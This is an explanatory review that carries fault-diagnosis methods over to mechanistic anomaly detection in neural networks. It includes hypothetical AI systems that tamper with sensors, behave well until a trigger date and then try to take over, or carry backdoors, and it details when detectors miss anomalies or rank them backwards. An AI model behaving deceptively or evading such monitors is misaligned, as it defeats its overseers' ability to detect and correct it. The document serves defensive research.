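The observed pattern, from r1 to r4, is 1, 0, 1, 1, which matches only the column for sensor 3. The size of the error does not matter, so the engineer doesn't need to know whether the sensor has drifted, stuck or lost its connection.

The residuals r3 and r4 add no numerical information, since they can be calculated from r1 and r2. But without them, sensors 1 and 2 would have the same column in the table. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet point out that engineers generally regard a relation as redundant if it is a linear combination of others. Such a relation may still help isolate a fault if it leaves out a part that the others include.

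Another way to distinguish the sensors is to look at the values of r1 and r2 rather than only at whether they are zero. An error of size e changes the pair (r1, r2) from (0, 0) to one of these values:

- (−e, −e) if it is in sensor 1
- (−e, e) if it is in sensor 2
- (e, 0) if it is in sensor 3
- (0, e) if it is in sensor 4.

On a graph with r1 on one axis and r2 on the other, each sensor's errors lie along a different line through the origin.

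Lou and colleagues describe residuals geometrically. If a second sensor always shows α times the first sensor's reading, the normal pairs of readings lie on the line y2 = αy1. The residual y2 − αy1 is proportional to the distance from that line. With more sensors, the normal readings fill a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, and the residuals measure departures from it. Li and colleagues estimate this space from recordings of fault-free operation instead of deriving it from equations. They use a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to separate the directions that describe normal behaviour from the rest, then measure new data along the rest.

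### Non-zero residuals as conflicts

A non-zero residual in control theory corresponds to a conflict in AI diagnosis, which is a set of parts that cannot all be working. Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis* (2000), define the support of a residual as the set of parts whose equations were used to derive it. If all of these parts work, their equations hold and the residual must be zero. If the residual isn't zero, at least one of them has failed, so the support is a conflict. A longer paper from the same collaboration, *Conflicts Versus Analytical Redundancy Relations* (2004), proves that the two approaches are equivalent under stated conditions.

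The circuit of three multipliers and two adders has three such residuals. With w1, w2 and w3 for the correct products of M1, M2 and M3, they are:

| Residual | Support | Value when the outputs are 10 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 − w1 − w2 | {M1, M2, A1} | 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 |
| A2 − w2 − w3 | {M2, M3, A2} | 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 |
| A1 − A2 − w1 + w3 | {M1, M3, A1, A2} | 10 − 12 − 6 + 6 = −2 |

The supports of the two non-zero residuals are the two minimal conflicts that logical diagnosis finds in this circuit, so they lead to the same four minimal diagnoses.

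The supports give every minimal conflict only if the engineer has derived enough residuals. With r1 and r2 alone, the readings 5, 3, 9 and 2 would give only one conflict, between sensors 1, 2 and 3. Sensor 1 would remain a suspect, although an error in sensor 1 alone cannot explain the readings. If sensors 2, 3 and 4 were right, x2 would be 3, but sensor 3 would then imply that x1 is 6 and sensor 4 that x1 is 5. Any two readings are consistent with some values of x1 and x2, but any three must satisfy one relation. Adding r3 and r4 solves the problem because the four residuals together test that relation for every group of three sensors.

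In practice, the engineering and logical approaches differ mainly in when the work takes place. Engineers derive residuals before the system runs, so a small onboard computer only has to evaluate a few formulas. A logical program searches for conflicts after the observations arrive, which takes longer. But if the system changes, the logical program only needs an updated description, whereas engineers have to derive the affected residuals again.

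### Whether a zero residual clears its parts

When reading the signature table, the engineer also assumes that r2 would have changed if sensor 1, 2 or 4 had failed. Because r2 is zero, the engineer rules out those three sensors, and concludes partly on that basis that sensor 3 is faulty.

Logical diagnosis does not draw this conclusion. It uses only the three non-zero residuals, whose supports are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and finds four minimal diagnoses. All of them fit the readings 5, 3, 9 and 2 exactly:

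| Faulty sensors | True x1 and x2 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 and 3 | Sensor 3 reads 1 too high |
| 1 and 2 | 5.5 and 3.5 | Both read 0.5 too low |
| 1 and 4 | 6 and 3 | Both read 1 too low |
| 2 and 4 | 5 and 4 | Sensor 2 reads 1 too low, sensor 4 reads 1 too high |

In the last three rows, two errors cancel in r2. Since the readings are identical in every row, no calculation with them can rule out any of these possibilities. An engineer can only say that one faulty sensor is more likely than two, or take another measurement.

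Cordier and colleagues call the engineers' assumption exoneration and observe that control engineers usually make it without stating it. It says that a faulty part always affects every residual whose support includes it, and that multiple faults never cancel each other. The first claim can be false even for a single fault. If sensor 1 is stuck at 5, all the residuals stay zero while x1 is 5.

In the multiplier circuit, exoneration clears M2, M3 and A2 because the second residual is zero, leaving only M1, A1 or both as suspects. In de Kleer and Williams's test, the faulty parts were M2 and A2, so a signature table would have excluded the correct answer from the start.

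Travé-Massuyès and Escobet describe another case with three water tanks in a row, where each tank can leak and each of the three pipes can be blocked. When only the third residual is non-zero, the signature table gives a leak in the first tank as the sole diagnosis. The logical method also includes a blockage in either of two pipes, because either blockage might leave the other residuals at zero. When the first two residuals are non-zero and the third is zero, a table limited to single faults has no matching column and so gives no diagnosis, while the logical method finds six pairs of faults. An engineer could add a column for every combination of faults, but with m possible faults the table would need 2ᵐ − 1 columns.

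The two traditions agree once they make the same assumption. Cordier and colleagues replace each 1 in the table with an X, meaning that the fault may or may not make the residual non-zero. With this change and a complete set of residuals, the table gives the same diagnoses as the logical method. The table also becomes less decisive, because a zero residual no longer rules out any faults.

Exoneration is often a reasonable risk. If two sensors drift independently, their errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, and a shorter list of possible faults saves time. Exoneration is much less safe when faults have a common cause. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 share a power supply, and a voltage drop makes both read too low by the same amount. The errors then cancel in r2 every time, and the table wrongly identifies sensor 3 as faulty. Someone who wanted to cause a wrong diagnosis could deliberately choose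 errors that cancel in this way.

*Multiple faults diagnosis using causal graph* (Fliss and Tagina, 2012) compared the methods on a simulated three-tank system. Signature matching correctly located two of twelve fault combinations, while a logical method located six. Fliss and Tagina attribute the poor result to signatures reducing diagnosis to pattern matching. The comparison is only weak evidence against exoneration itself, since the simulation was small and the logical method also used fault models.

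Sometimes we can prove that a fault must show up instead of assuming it. Verdière and Orange represent faults as constant changes in a model's parameters and derive expressions that we can estimate from measurements. For each combination of faults, they use algebra to check whether an expression must be zero or can never be zero, given the limits on the parameters. An entry in their table can therefore be backed by a proof that the faults will not cancel, but only if someone has described those faults in advance as changes to particular parameters.

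## What counts as an anomalous mechanism in a neural network

Both diagnosis traditions start from a description of how the system should work. A neural network doesn't come with one, so we have to define a normal mechanism before we can detect an anomalous one. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC proposed a definition based on explaining why the network gives its usual outputs on a trusted set of inputs, then checking whether the same reasons account for a new output.

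### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and Xu imagine a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. A planning program could use the model to help guard the diamond, by considering many possible actions and choosing one after which the model predicts the cameras will still show the diamond. But some of these actions keep the diamond safe, while others only make it look safe, for instance by feeding the cameras a false picture. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the same risk for AI systems meant to protect people.

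The predicted pictures are identical in the two cases, so the output alone cannot distinguish them, but the reasons behind the prediction may differ. Suppose that in every trusted example the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Christiano and Xu want to know how the model's weights produce the prediction of an unchanged diamond from these inputs. Perhaps the model represents the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light to the cameras in the same pattern from frame to frame.

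If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay in place. If the thief tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails at a different step, because light from the vault no longer determines the picture.

To state the general problem, Christiano and Xu use a function f that turns each input into a number, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear on camera. E[f] is the average of f over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the output deviates from this average by

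f(x*) − E[f].

The problem is to find how much of this deviation comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on the trusted set, and how much comes from new reasons.

Suppose the average is 0.90 and the new output is 0.95, a deviation of 0.05. If a stronger lock accounts for all of it, nothing is anomalous. But the diamond's absence might instead lower the probability by 0.85 while a false camera feed raises it by 0.90. The deviation is still 0.05, but a new reason has raised the output while the normal ones lowered it. Detecting this requires examining the contributions separately, because they nearly cancel in the total, as two faults can in a residual.

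In an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) gave another example, an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu assumed that training covers only the first 40 days. He replied that any full argument for why the system behaves well in training must then include the step "the check always finds that day 50 has not come". This step is false on day 50, so a detector could raise an alarm even if nobody knew what the system was about to do. In this sense, a mechanism includes conditions that merely happened to hold throughout training.

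It is less clear how much a mechanism can change before it counts as a different one. Xu would not flag a network that has learned to add and now adds larger numbers by the same algorithm. If the mechanism were described in great detail, almost every input would count as an anomaly. A very loose description, such as "does whatever serves its goals", could fit a deceptive model both before and after it turned on its users, so the change would not count as an anomaly.

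Keenan and colleagues use a working definition that avoids explicit explanations. They measure how much of an output the trusted examples account for, and treat the output as anomalous if that amount is small. This definition is easier to turn into a test, but the test measures similarity to known cases and does not give a reason.

Under either definition, "anomalous" means "different from the trusted set", not necessarily "bad". Christiano and Xu suggest testing detectors on a language model that writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The error may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, or it may arise because the model has the right answer but predicts that the character would not know it. If the trusted set contains only errors of the first kind, errors of the second kind are anomalous, even though they reflect more skilful writing.

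### Choosing which reasons to trust

A model may have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe, and nobody may know which of them are bad. Even if no trusted example involves tampering, the model may have given tampering a small probability, and a complete explanation of its predictions would then include it. Christiano and Xu propose an algorithm for this situation:

1. Find an explanation of the normal behaviour on the trusted set, made up of separate mechanisms.
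2. Choose a tolerance ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for.
3. Form sub-explanations by keeping some of the mechanisms and leaving out others. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour.
4. For a new input, find how much of the output each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the lowest figure.
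5. If that figure is low, treat the output as anomalous.

Suppose that the diamond looks safe for one of three reasons. Nobody tries to steal it (a share of 0.7), a guard stops the thief (0.299), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.001). With ε = 0.002, a sub-explanation must account for at least 0.998 of the normal behaviour:

| Mechanisms kept | Share accounted for | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
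| No attempt, guard, tampering | 1.000 | Yes |
| No attempt, guard | 0.999 | Yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.701 | No |
| Guard, tampering | 0.300 | No |
| Any one alone | 0.700 at most | No |

If the diamond looks safe on a new input because a guard stopped the thief, both plausibly good sub-explanations fully account for the output, and the algorithm raises no alarm. If it looks safe because of tampering, the sub-explanation without tampering accounts for none of the output, so the lowest share is zero and the algorithm raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the output comes from a mechanism that is missing from the explanation altogether. If the guard accounts for 40% of an output and tampering for 60%, the lowest share is 40%, and the user has to decide whether that is low enough for an alarm.

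When each output has a single reason, as here, the search amounts to flagging any output whose reason has a share of ε or less. The choice of ε therefore matters. With ε = 0.0005, every sub-explanation must include tampering, so the algorithm accepts tampering as normal. With ε = 0.35, "no attempt" is plausibly a good explanation on its own, and the algorithm flags every case in which a guard stopped a thief.

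For some explanations, no value of ε excludes tampering without also excluding harmless mechanisms. If a thousand harmless mechanisms each have a share of about 0.001 and tampering has the same share, any ε large enough to exclude tampering also excludes each harmless mechanism, and every output raises an alarm. Christiano and Xu give a version with a billion mechanisms and consider the problem manageable, because developers could make ε smaller by preparing a cleaner trusted set. They are much more concerned about false alarms on harmless but new behaviour, such as a clever defence against a first robbery.

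The algorithm also assumes that an explanation divides into mechanisms as a sum divides into terms. Christiano and Xu note that real explanations won't divide so neatly. They also warn against letting a sub-explanation accept or reject individual cases at will, because the result would then depend on which cases it selected rather than on the mechanisms.

### How the algorithm differs from logical diagnosis

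Logical diagnosis, like ARC's algorithm, searches over sets of trusted components. It divides the parts of a circuit into those that may have failed and those assumed to work, then checks whether the parts assumed to work are consistent with the observations. ARC's algorithm checks whether a trusted subset of the mechanisms accounts for the output. Both methods limit how much they exclude. Diagnosis prefers minimal sets of failed parts, while ARC's algorithm leaves out at most a share ε of the normal behaviour.

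Model-based diagnosis assumes that parts work until observations contradict this, whereas ARC's algorithm assumes that a rare mechanism is bad. In the tampering example, the full explanation accounts for the output. A logical diagnosis program given that explanation as its system description would find no contradiction and return the empty set, meaning that no part has to have failed. ARC's algorithm raises an alarm because a slightly smaller explanation, which could be the complete list of good reasons, does not account for the output.

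Diagnosis also normally begins with a visible problem. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) introduces diagnosis with the example of the Space Shuttle, which reportedly had over 2.5 million moving parts, too many to check one by one when the system "fails to perform as intended". In the vault, no problem is visible because the cameras show what everyone hopes to see. The closest case in the multiplier circuit is the one in which three faulty parts cancel out and both adders still output 12. An engineer has to measure a point inside the circuit to detect those faults, and in the vault case the evidence likewise has to come from inside the network.

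Activations inside a neural network are easy to read because the computer running it can record all of them. But an activation has no specified correct value, unlike the output of a multiplier, which should be 6 if its inputs are 2 and 3. A recording is therefore useful only together with some account of what is normal.

### Three meanings of "fault"

For a neural network, at least three different system descriptions could serve as the reference, and each gives the word "fault" a different meaning. Suppose someone asks a language model for the sum of 36 and 59:

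| What goes wrong | Reference | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware miscalculates | The weights and the rules of arithmetic | A defective chip multiplies two numbers wrongly, and the model answers 97 | Repeat the calculation on another machine |
| The network violates a specification | The task | The chip works, but training produced a poor method of adding, and the model answers 94 | Compare the answer with 95 |
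| The mechanism departs from an explanation | An account of how the network normally adds | The chip works and the answer is 95, but a trigger phrase made the model recall a stored answer instead of adding | Compare the internal process with the normal one |

A specification violation, an anomalous mechanism and a hardware fault can each occur without the others. If a model used the same poor method on every trusted example, a wrong answer from that method would violate the specification, but the mechanism would be normal. A backdoor that produces wrong answers violates the specification and departs from the normal mechanism, even though the hardware runs the weights correctly.

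Diagnosis methods carry over most directly to hardware faults, because the weights then provide a complete and exact system description. The methods have also been used on violated specifications. *Modeling State in Software Debugging of VHDL-RTL Designs* applies them to code that describes digital circuits, and Orvalho and colleagues applied them to student programs. Mechanistic anomaly detection concerns the remaining meaning of "anomalous", for which nobody has a ready-made reference, so it depends on whether someone can produce the explanation.

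### ARC's work on explanations

ARC's early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* split the plan into three tasks: define what an explanation is, find explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a particular output occurred because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. It had no simple argument that finding explanations was feasible and saw this as the main technical risk.

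ARC proposes heuristic arguments as explanations. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a system without proving the result. It starts from simple assumptions, such as that two events are independent, which are revised when someone points out a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability only by watching for the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ trials, whereas estimating the probabilities of the three events separately takes about three million.

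ARC expects the explanation of a network to be written in a formal language, as input for an algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour rather than for human readers. It expects that the explanation may be as large as the network itself. To stop an explanation from simply stating the right answer, ARC requires it to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

The algorithm is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and outputs 1 on each of the hundred that someone has tried, while the explanation predicts an average output of 0. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average at 1. ARC's method would count only the hundred known cases, giving an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, until someone explained why the other inputs should also produce 1. This rule is meant for models that behave well on every test but might not on other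 inputs.

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by whether they estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met this standard for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and random inputs from a normal distribution. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

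The method calculates how the whole distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input. Take a unit that multiplies two independent inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. If each input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the method tracks cumulants, which include the mean, variance and covariance, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution.

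Wu and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently accurate estimates in wide networks with polynomial activation functions, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width, the number of units in a layer. They also ran experiments with the more common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did to reach the same error.

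A network with random weights has no learned mechanisms to tell apart. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Training can make particular higher-order relations between units important, and the current method would miss them. ARC hopes to build up an explanation during training that identifies these relations, and in 2025 it reported partial progress for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

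A detector has to decide whether one particular output arose in the normal way, so even a good estimate of average behaviour would not be enough. In June 2026 ARC's Mike Winer wrote that nobody had stated the hope of mechanistic anomaly detection as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that it had mostly been set aside for now. Outside ARC, the web essay *MAD Agenda* aims to define the problem and propose conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

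ARC is still working on the explanations themselves. Christiano returned as its executive director in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes the plan as two bets: that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the program. He considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

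ARC has an outline of a definition, an algorithm that would use an explanation, and a way of analysing random networks, but it does not have an explanation of a trained network that could serve as a system description.

### A slow, trusted model as the reference

Developers can avoid defining "normal" by using a second model as the standard. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Suppose developers have a slow model T that they trust, and train a fast model U to do the same tasks. They worry that U gives good answers in training but will act against them later. An anomaly is then a case in which U acts differently than T would. The detector has to detect this in about the time U takes to run, without running T.

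This might be possible. U must have learned to compute T's answers in order to imitate them, so the right parts of U might reveal what T would do even when U outputs something else. ARC's rough idea, as Matolcsi understood it, was to find parts of U and T that play equivalent roles.

Matolcsi doubts that such parts exist in general. In chess, for example, T could be the minimax algorithm, which takes exponential time to examine every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. U could be a strong neural network that chooses moves quickly. The two would often agree, but Matolcsi cannot imagine matching U's activations to the steps of minimax. He sees a similar difficulty when T writes out a long chain of reasoning and U answers at once, and a worse one when either can search the internet or consult people.

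In diagnostic terms, T specifies the output of the whole system but not the behaviour of U's parts. Developers can therefore recognise a bad move after running T, but they can't use T to tell which activations in U are normal. They can still use T to check examples for a trusted set. Matolcsi concludes that they would then still face the general problem of detecting anomalies from examples, with little further benefit from having T.

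In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi asked how ARC would decide which facts need an explanation. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, so only facts about outside data would remain unexplained. Under that aim, ARC should be able to predict from a chess model's workings how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

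If ARC could do this, it might explain U's moves directly, without matching U to minimax. The reply would therefore avoid the chess objection rather than answer it, and it depends on ARC being able to explain trained networks.

### The argument for the transfer

Researchers in fault diagnosis and mechanistic anomaly detection appear to have made little use of each other's work. Christiano and Xu's 2022 post relates mechanistic anomaly detection to ordinary anomaly detection, backdoors and interpretability, but does not mention model-based diagnosis. The review of related work by Keenan and colleagues covers backdoor detection, adversarial attacks and singular learning theory (a mathematical framework for models whose parameters the data alone cannot determine), but does not mention model-based diagnosis either.

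*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the concept of observability from control theory to language models. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs. The paper proves that an outside observer can reconstruct the state of an ordinary language model if that state consists of the text so far, but that this is impossible for some other models. It does not address how to decide whether a state is normal.

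*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a graph of causes, such as one where X influences Y and Y influences Z. If someone records Y wrongly, Y no longer fits X and Z no longer fits Y. One measurement error explains both mismatches, while explaining them by changed mechanisms requires two changes at once, so the measurement error is more plausible. Logical diagnosis similarly prefers explanations with few failures. But the "mechanisms" here are relations between variables in a dataset, and the method needs a known or learned graph of them.

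The case for using diagnosis as a template for neural networks can be put as five premises:

1. A usable model of the network's normal operation exists.
2. The network divides into parts that someone can suspect separately.
3. An anomaly disturbs something that the test measures.
4. Normal operation in new situations does not disturb it.
5. The test needs no description of the anomaly.

If all five hold, a detector built only from knowledge of normal operation will flag anomalies that nobody foresaw, raise few false alarms and help find the part responsible.

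The model of normal operation matters most, because the other premises refer to it. It can be less complete than the kind of explanation ARC wants. A few reliable relations between activations might be enough for a useful test, just as engineers can check a velocity sensor against an acceleration sensor without modelling the engine. But the model must describe acceptable operation, not just whatever the network did on the trusted set.

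A system must be divided into components to isolate an anomaly, but not to detect one. Even for ordinary program code, *Modeling State in Software Debugging of VHDL-RTL Designs* calls the choice of components the crucial decision in building a diagnosis model. In a neural network, the candidate components include single units, attention heads, layers and directions in activation space, and a mechanism may be spread over many of them.

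Premises 3 and 4 are hard to satisfy together, because a test that measures more of the network is more likely to register an anomaly but also more likely to react to a harmless new input. Engineers can sometimes satisfy both by using equations to cancel a known disturbance, as Eichler and her colleagues did with the detuning of the laser's cavities. Nobody has equations that separate harmless novelty from a change of mechanism in a trained network.

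The last premise has good support in logical diagnosis. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) notes that Reiter's theory uses "weak-fault models", which describe only how components behave when they work. Control engineering supports the premise less fully, because engineers often use knowledge of where a fault would enter the equations to make sure that a residual responds to it, even if they don't know the fault's size or cause. Someone testing a neural network may have to choose what to measure without knowing where an anomaly would appear.

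## Learning normal operation from trusted data: detectors and their results

The first premise of model-based diagnosis is a usable model of normal operation. A trained network has no design document or explanation to provide one, so researchers who build detectors try to meet this premise by learning a summary from the trusted set. The detector then gives each new case an anomaly score, which replaces the residual. The score should be low when the network works as it did on the trusted set and high otherwise.

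### Mahalanobis distance

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, relative to how the group usually varies. Researchers run the network on the trusted set and record the activations at some layer. From these they compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. A new case with activations x gets the score

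d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose a layer has only two units. On the trusted set, each has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If the new activations differ from the mean by a and b, the formula becomes

d² = (a + b)² / 3.6 + (a − b)² / 0.4,

where 3.6 and 0.4 are the variances of the sum and the difference. Three new cases then get these scores:

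| Activations | a and b | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 2 and 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 and −1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 and 9 | 4 and 4 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The case with 6 and 4 is closer to the mean than the case with 7 and 7, but its Mahalanobis distance is greater because the two units usually rise and fall together. The a − b term works like a residual between two sensors that measure the same quantity, divided by the usual noise.

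A residual has no counterpart to the a + b term. If two speed sensors both show an unusually high speed, their difference stays at zero and triggers no alarm. The Mahalanobis distance is largest for the case with 9 and 9, even though the two units still agree. It can't distinguish a broken relation from an unusual operating point, because the covariance matrix describes how the activations varied on the trusted set, not which relations between them must hold.

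Real layers are much larger. A layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token, so the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. If it is estimated from only a few hundred examples, the matrix has no inverse. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a common remedy, which is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix.

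Researchers must also reduce a text with many tokens to one list of activations. Some average each activation over the tokens, but *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that this can hide an anomaly. If an activation is 0 on the first token and 10 on the second, its average is 5, the same as if it had been 5 on both.

### The Alice and Bob experiments

Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on models that answer correctly for Alice-like characters and by a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. In the addition task, the faulty rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other tasks covered city populations, hemispheres, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and of Mistral 7B, two open language models, on each task.

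The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter and used four names, while the test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names from each group. The gap in difficulty was deliberate because people can check easy answers but may need a detector for hard ones.

The simplest detectors used activations from the residual stream. Others used attribution, which estimates how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. A related method, probe shift, trained a small classifier to predict the model's answer from its activations, then estimated how much similar replacements would make the classifier's predictions less accurate. On Llama, the researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

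They turned these measurements into scores with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new case lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. For the sparse autoencoder, they also counted the features that were active on the new case but never on the trusted set.

These detectors worked online, which means that they learned only from the trusted set and judged each test case separately. An offline detector also receives the whole test set, without labels. The best offline method, quantum entropy, looks for a direction in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, and combines the distance along it with the Mahalanobis distance. These are the average AUROCs over all tasks:

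| Measurement | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
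| Activations (offline) | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The offline results probably make the detector look better than it is, because every Bob-like case uses the same faulty rule and the anomalies therefore form a group that the detector can find. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a blog post from the group that ran the experiment, this advantage could disappear if each anomaly were of a new type.

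With activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer, compared with 0.790 on questions where the two rules disagree. This is encouraging because it means the detector did not depend on wrong answers. It may still have responded to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to its use of the faulty rule, since the model has to do both.

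Detection performance differs sharply between tasks. With the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, the average AUROC is 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49, about chance, on the other five. Three of those five (science, hemisphere and sentence inference) are a poor test because Llama never properly learned to treat Bob-like names differently in them. Excluding these three raises the overall average from 0.74 to about 0.86. Llama did learn the faulty rule in the other two tasks, city populations and sentiment, but the detector scored only 0.49 and 0.54 on them.

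The best method also varied by task. On Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 for sentence inference with attribution, but only 0.513 with activations. For sentiment, activations did better, at 0.658 compared with 0.432 for attribution. The researchers could compare the methods because they knew which cases were anomalous, but someone with only a trusted set would have to choose a method without knowing which works best.

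An engineer adds a second residual because it depends on different parts of the system. Most of the activation-based detectors instead made the same distinctions, so using several would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the sparse autoencoder's feature count. The correlation with attribution was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve detection.

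EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the difference in detector performance between Llama and Mistral to how far apart each model's normal and anomalous activations were. The group measured this by dividing the squared distance between the average normal and average anomalous activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority.

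### Scores worse than chance

On the science questions, the Mahalanobis distance on Llama had an AUROC of 0.365, so it usually gave normal cases higher anomaly scores than anomalous ones. One likely cause is that the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A model that answered a hard question correctly therefore gave an answer it had almost never given on the trusted set.

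The city populations had an equally extreme shift, but the local outlier factor still reached 0.987 on Mistral. A change in the usual answer therefore does not always mislead a detector.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, describes another way for a distance score to rank cases backwards. Suppose normal cases lie either 2 below or 2 above the trusted mean, while all anomalous cases lie 1 above it. Every anomalous case is then closer to the trusted mean than any normal case and gets a lower score, even though the normal group's centre is exactly on the trusted mean and the anomalous group's centre is not. In general, a group's mean squared distance from the trusted mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread, so a tight group can score low even if its centre is unusual.

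Saghir found this pattern in small language models. Distance from ordinary tweets detected hateful tweets with an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 using the same measurements. The measurements could therefore help separate the two groups, but the distance tended to rank hateful tweets as more ordinary than the ordinary ones. Reversing the score would help, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled anomalies.

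Saghir also found that a detector can appear to work when it is only measuring something trivial, such as message length. One score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the messages were of similar length. The fixed names in the first Alice and Bob data may have similarly inflated the average AUROC of 0.95 that EleutherAI reports on it.

### Changing the weights and watching the loss

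Keenan and colleagues use influence functions instead of activations. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour on one example is connected to its behaviour on another. Suppose a network recognises airplanes partly by their wings. A small weight change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on many ordinary airplane pictures together. It should have less effect on a picture that the network labels "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, since that label depends on other weights.

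The method works as follows:

1. Record the network's answer for each trusted case and each test case.
2. Change all the weights slightly. Each change combines a step that lowers the loss on a separate set of clean examples, a pull back towards the original weights and some random noise.
3. Compute the loss of every case with the new weights, treating the network's original answer as correct.
4. Repeat this many times, so that each case has a long series of losses.
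5. Correlate the test case's series with that of each trusted case and average the results. A low average means that the case is anomalous.

Because the loss refers to the original answer, the method needs no correct labels and examines what the network actually did. Four changes of weights might give these losses:

| Weights | Trusted airplane | New ordinary airplane | Picture with the trigger |
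|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Change 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Change 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The trusted airplane has a correlation of 0.95 with the new ordinary one and zero with the picture containing the trigger. The separation is less clear in real networks, and Keenan and colleagues derive a mathematical condition under which it is large enough.

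They first tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. The test covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, in each of which the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. They compared methods by their defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets close to 1. If a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 89%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

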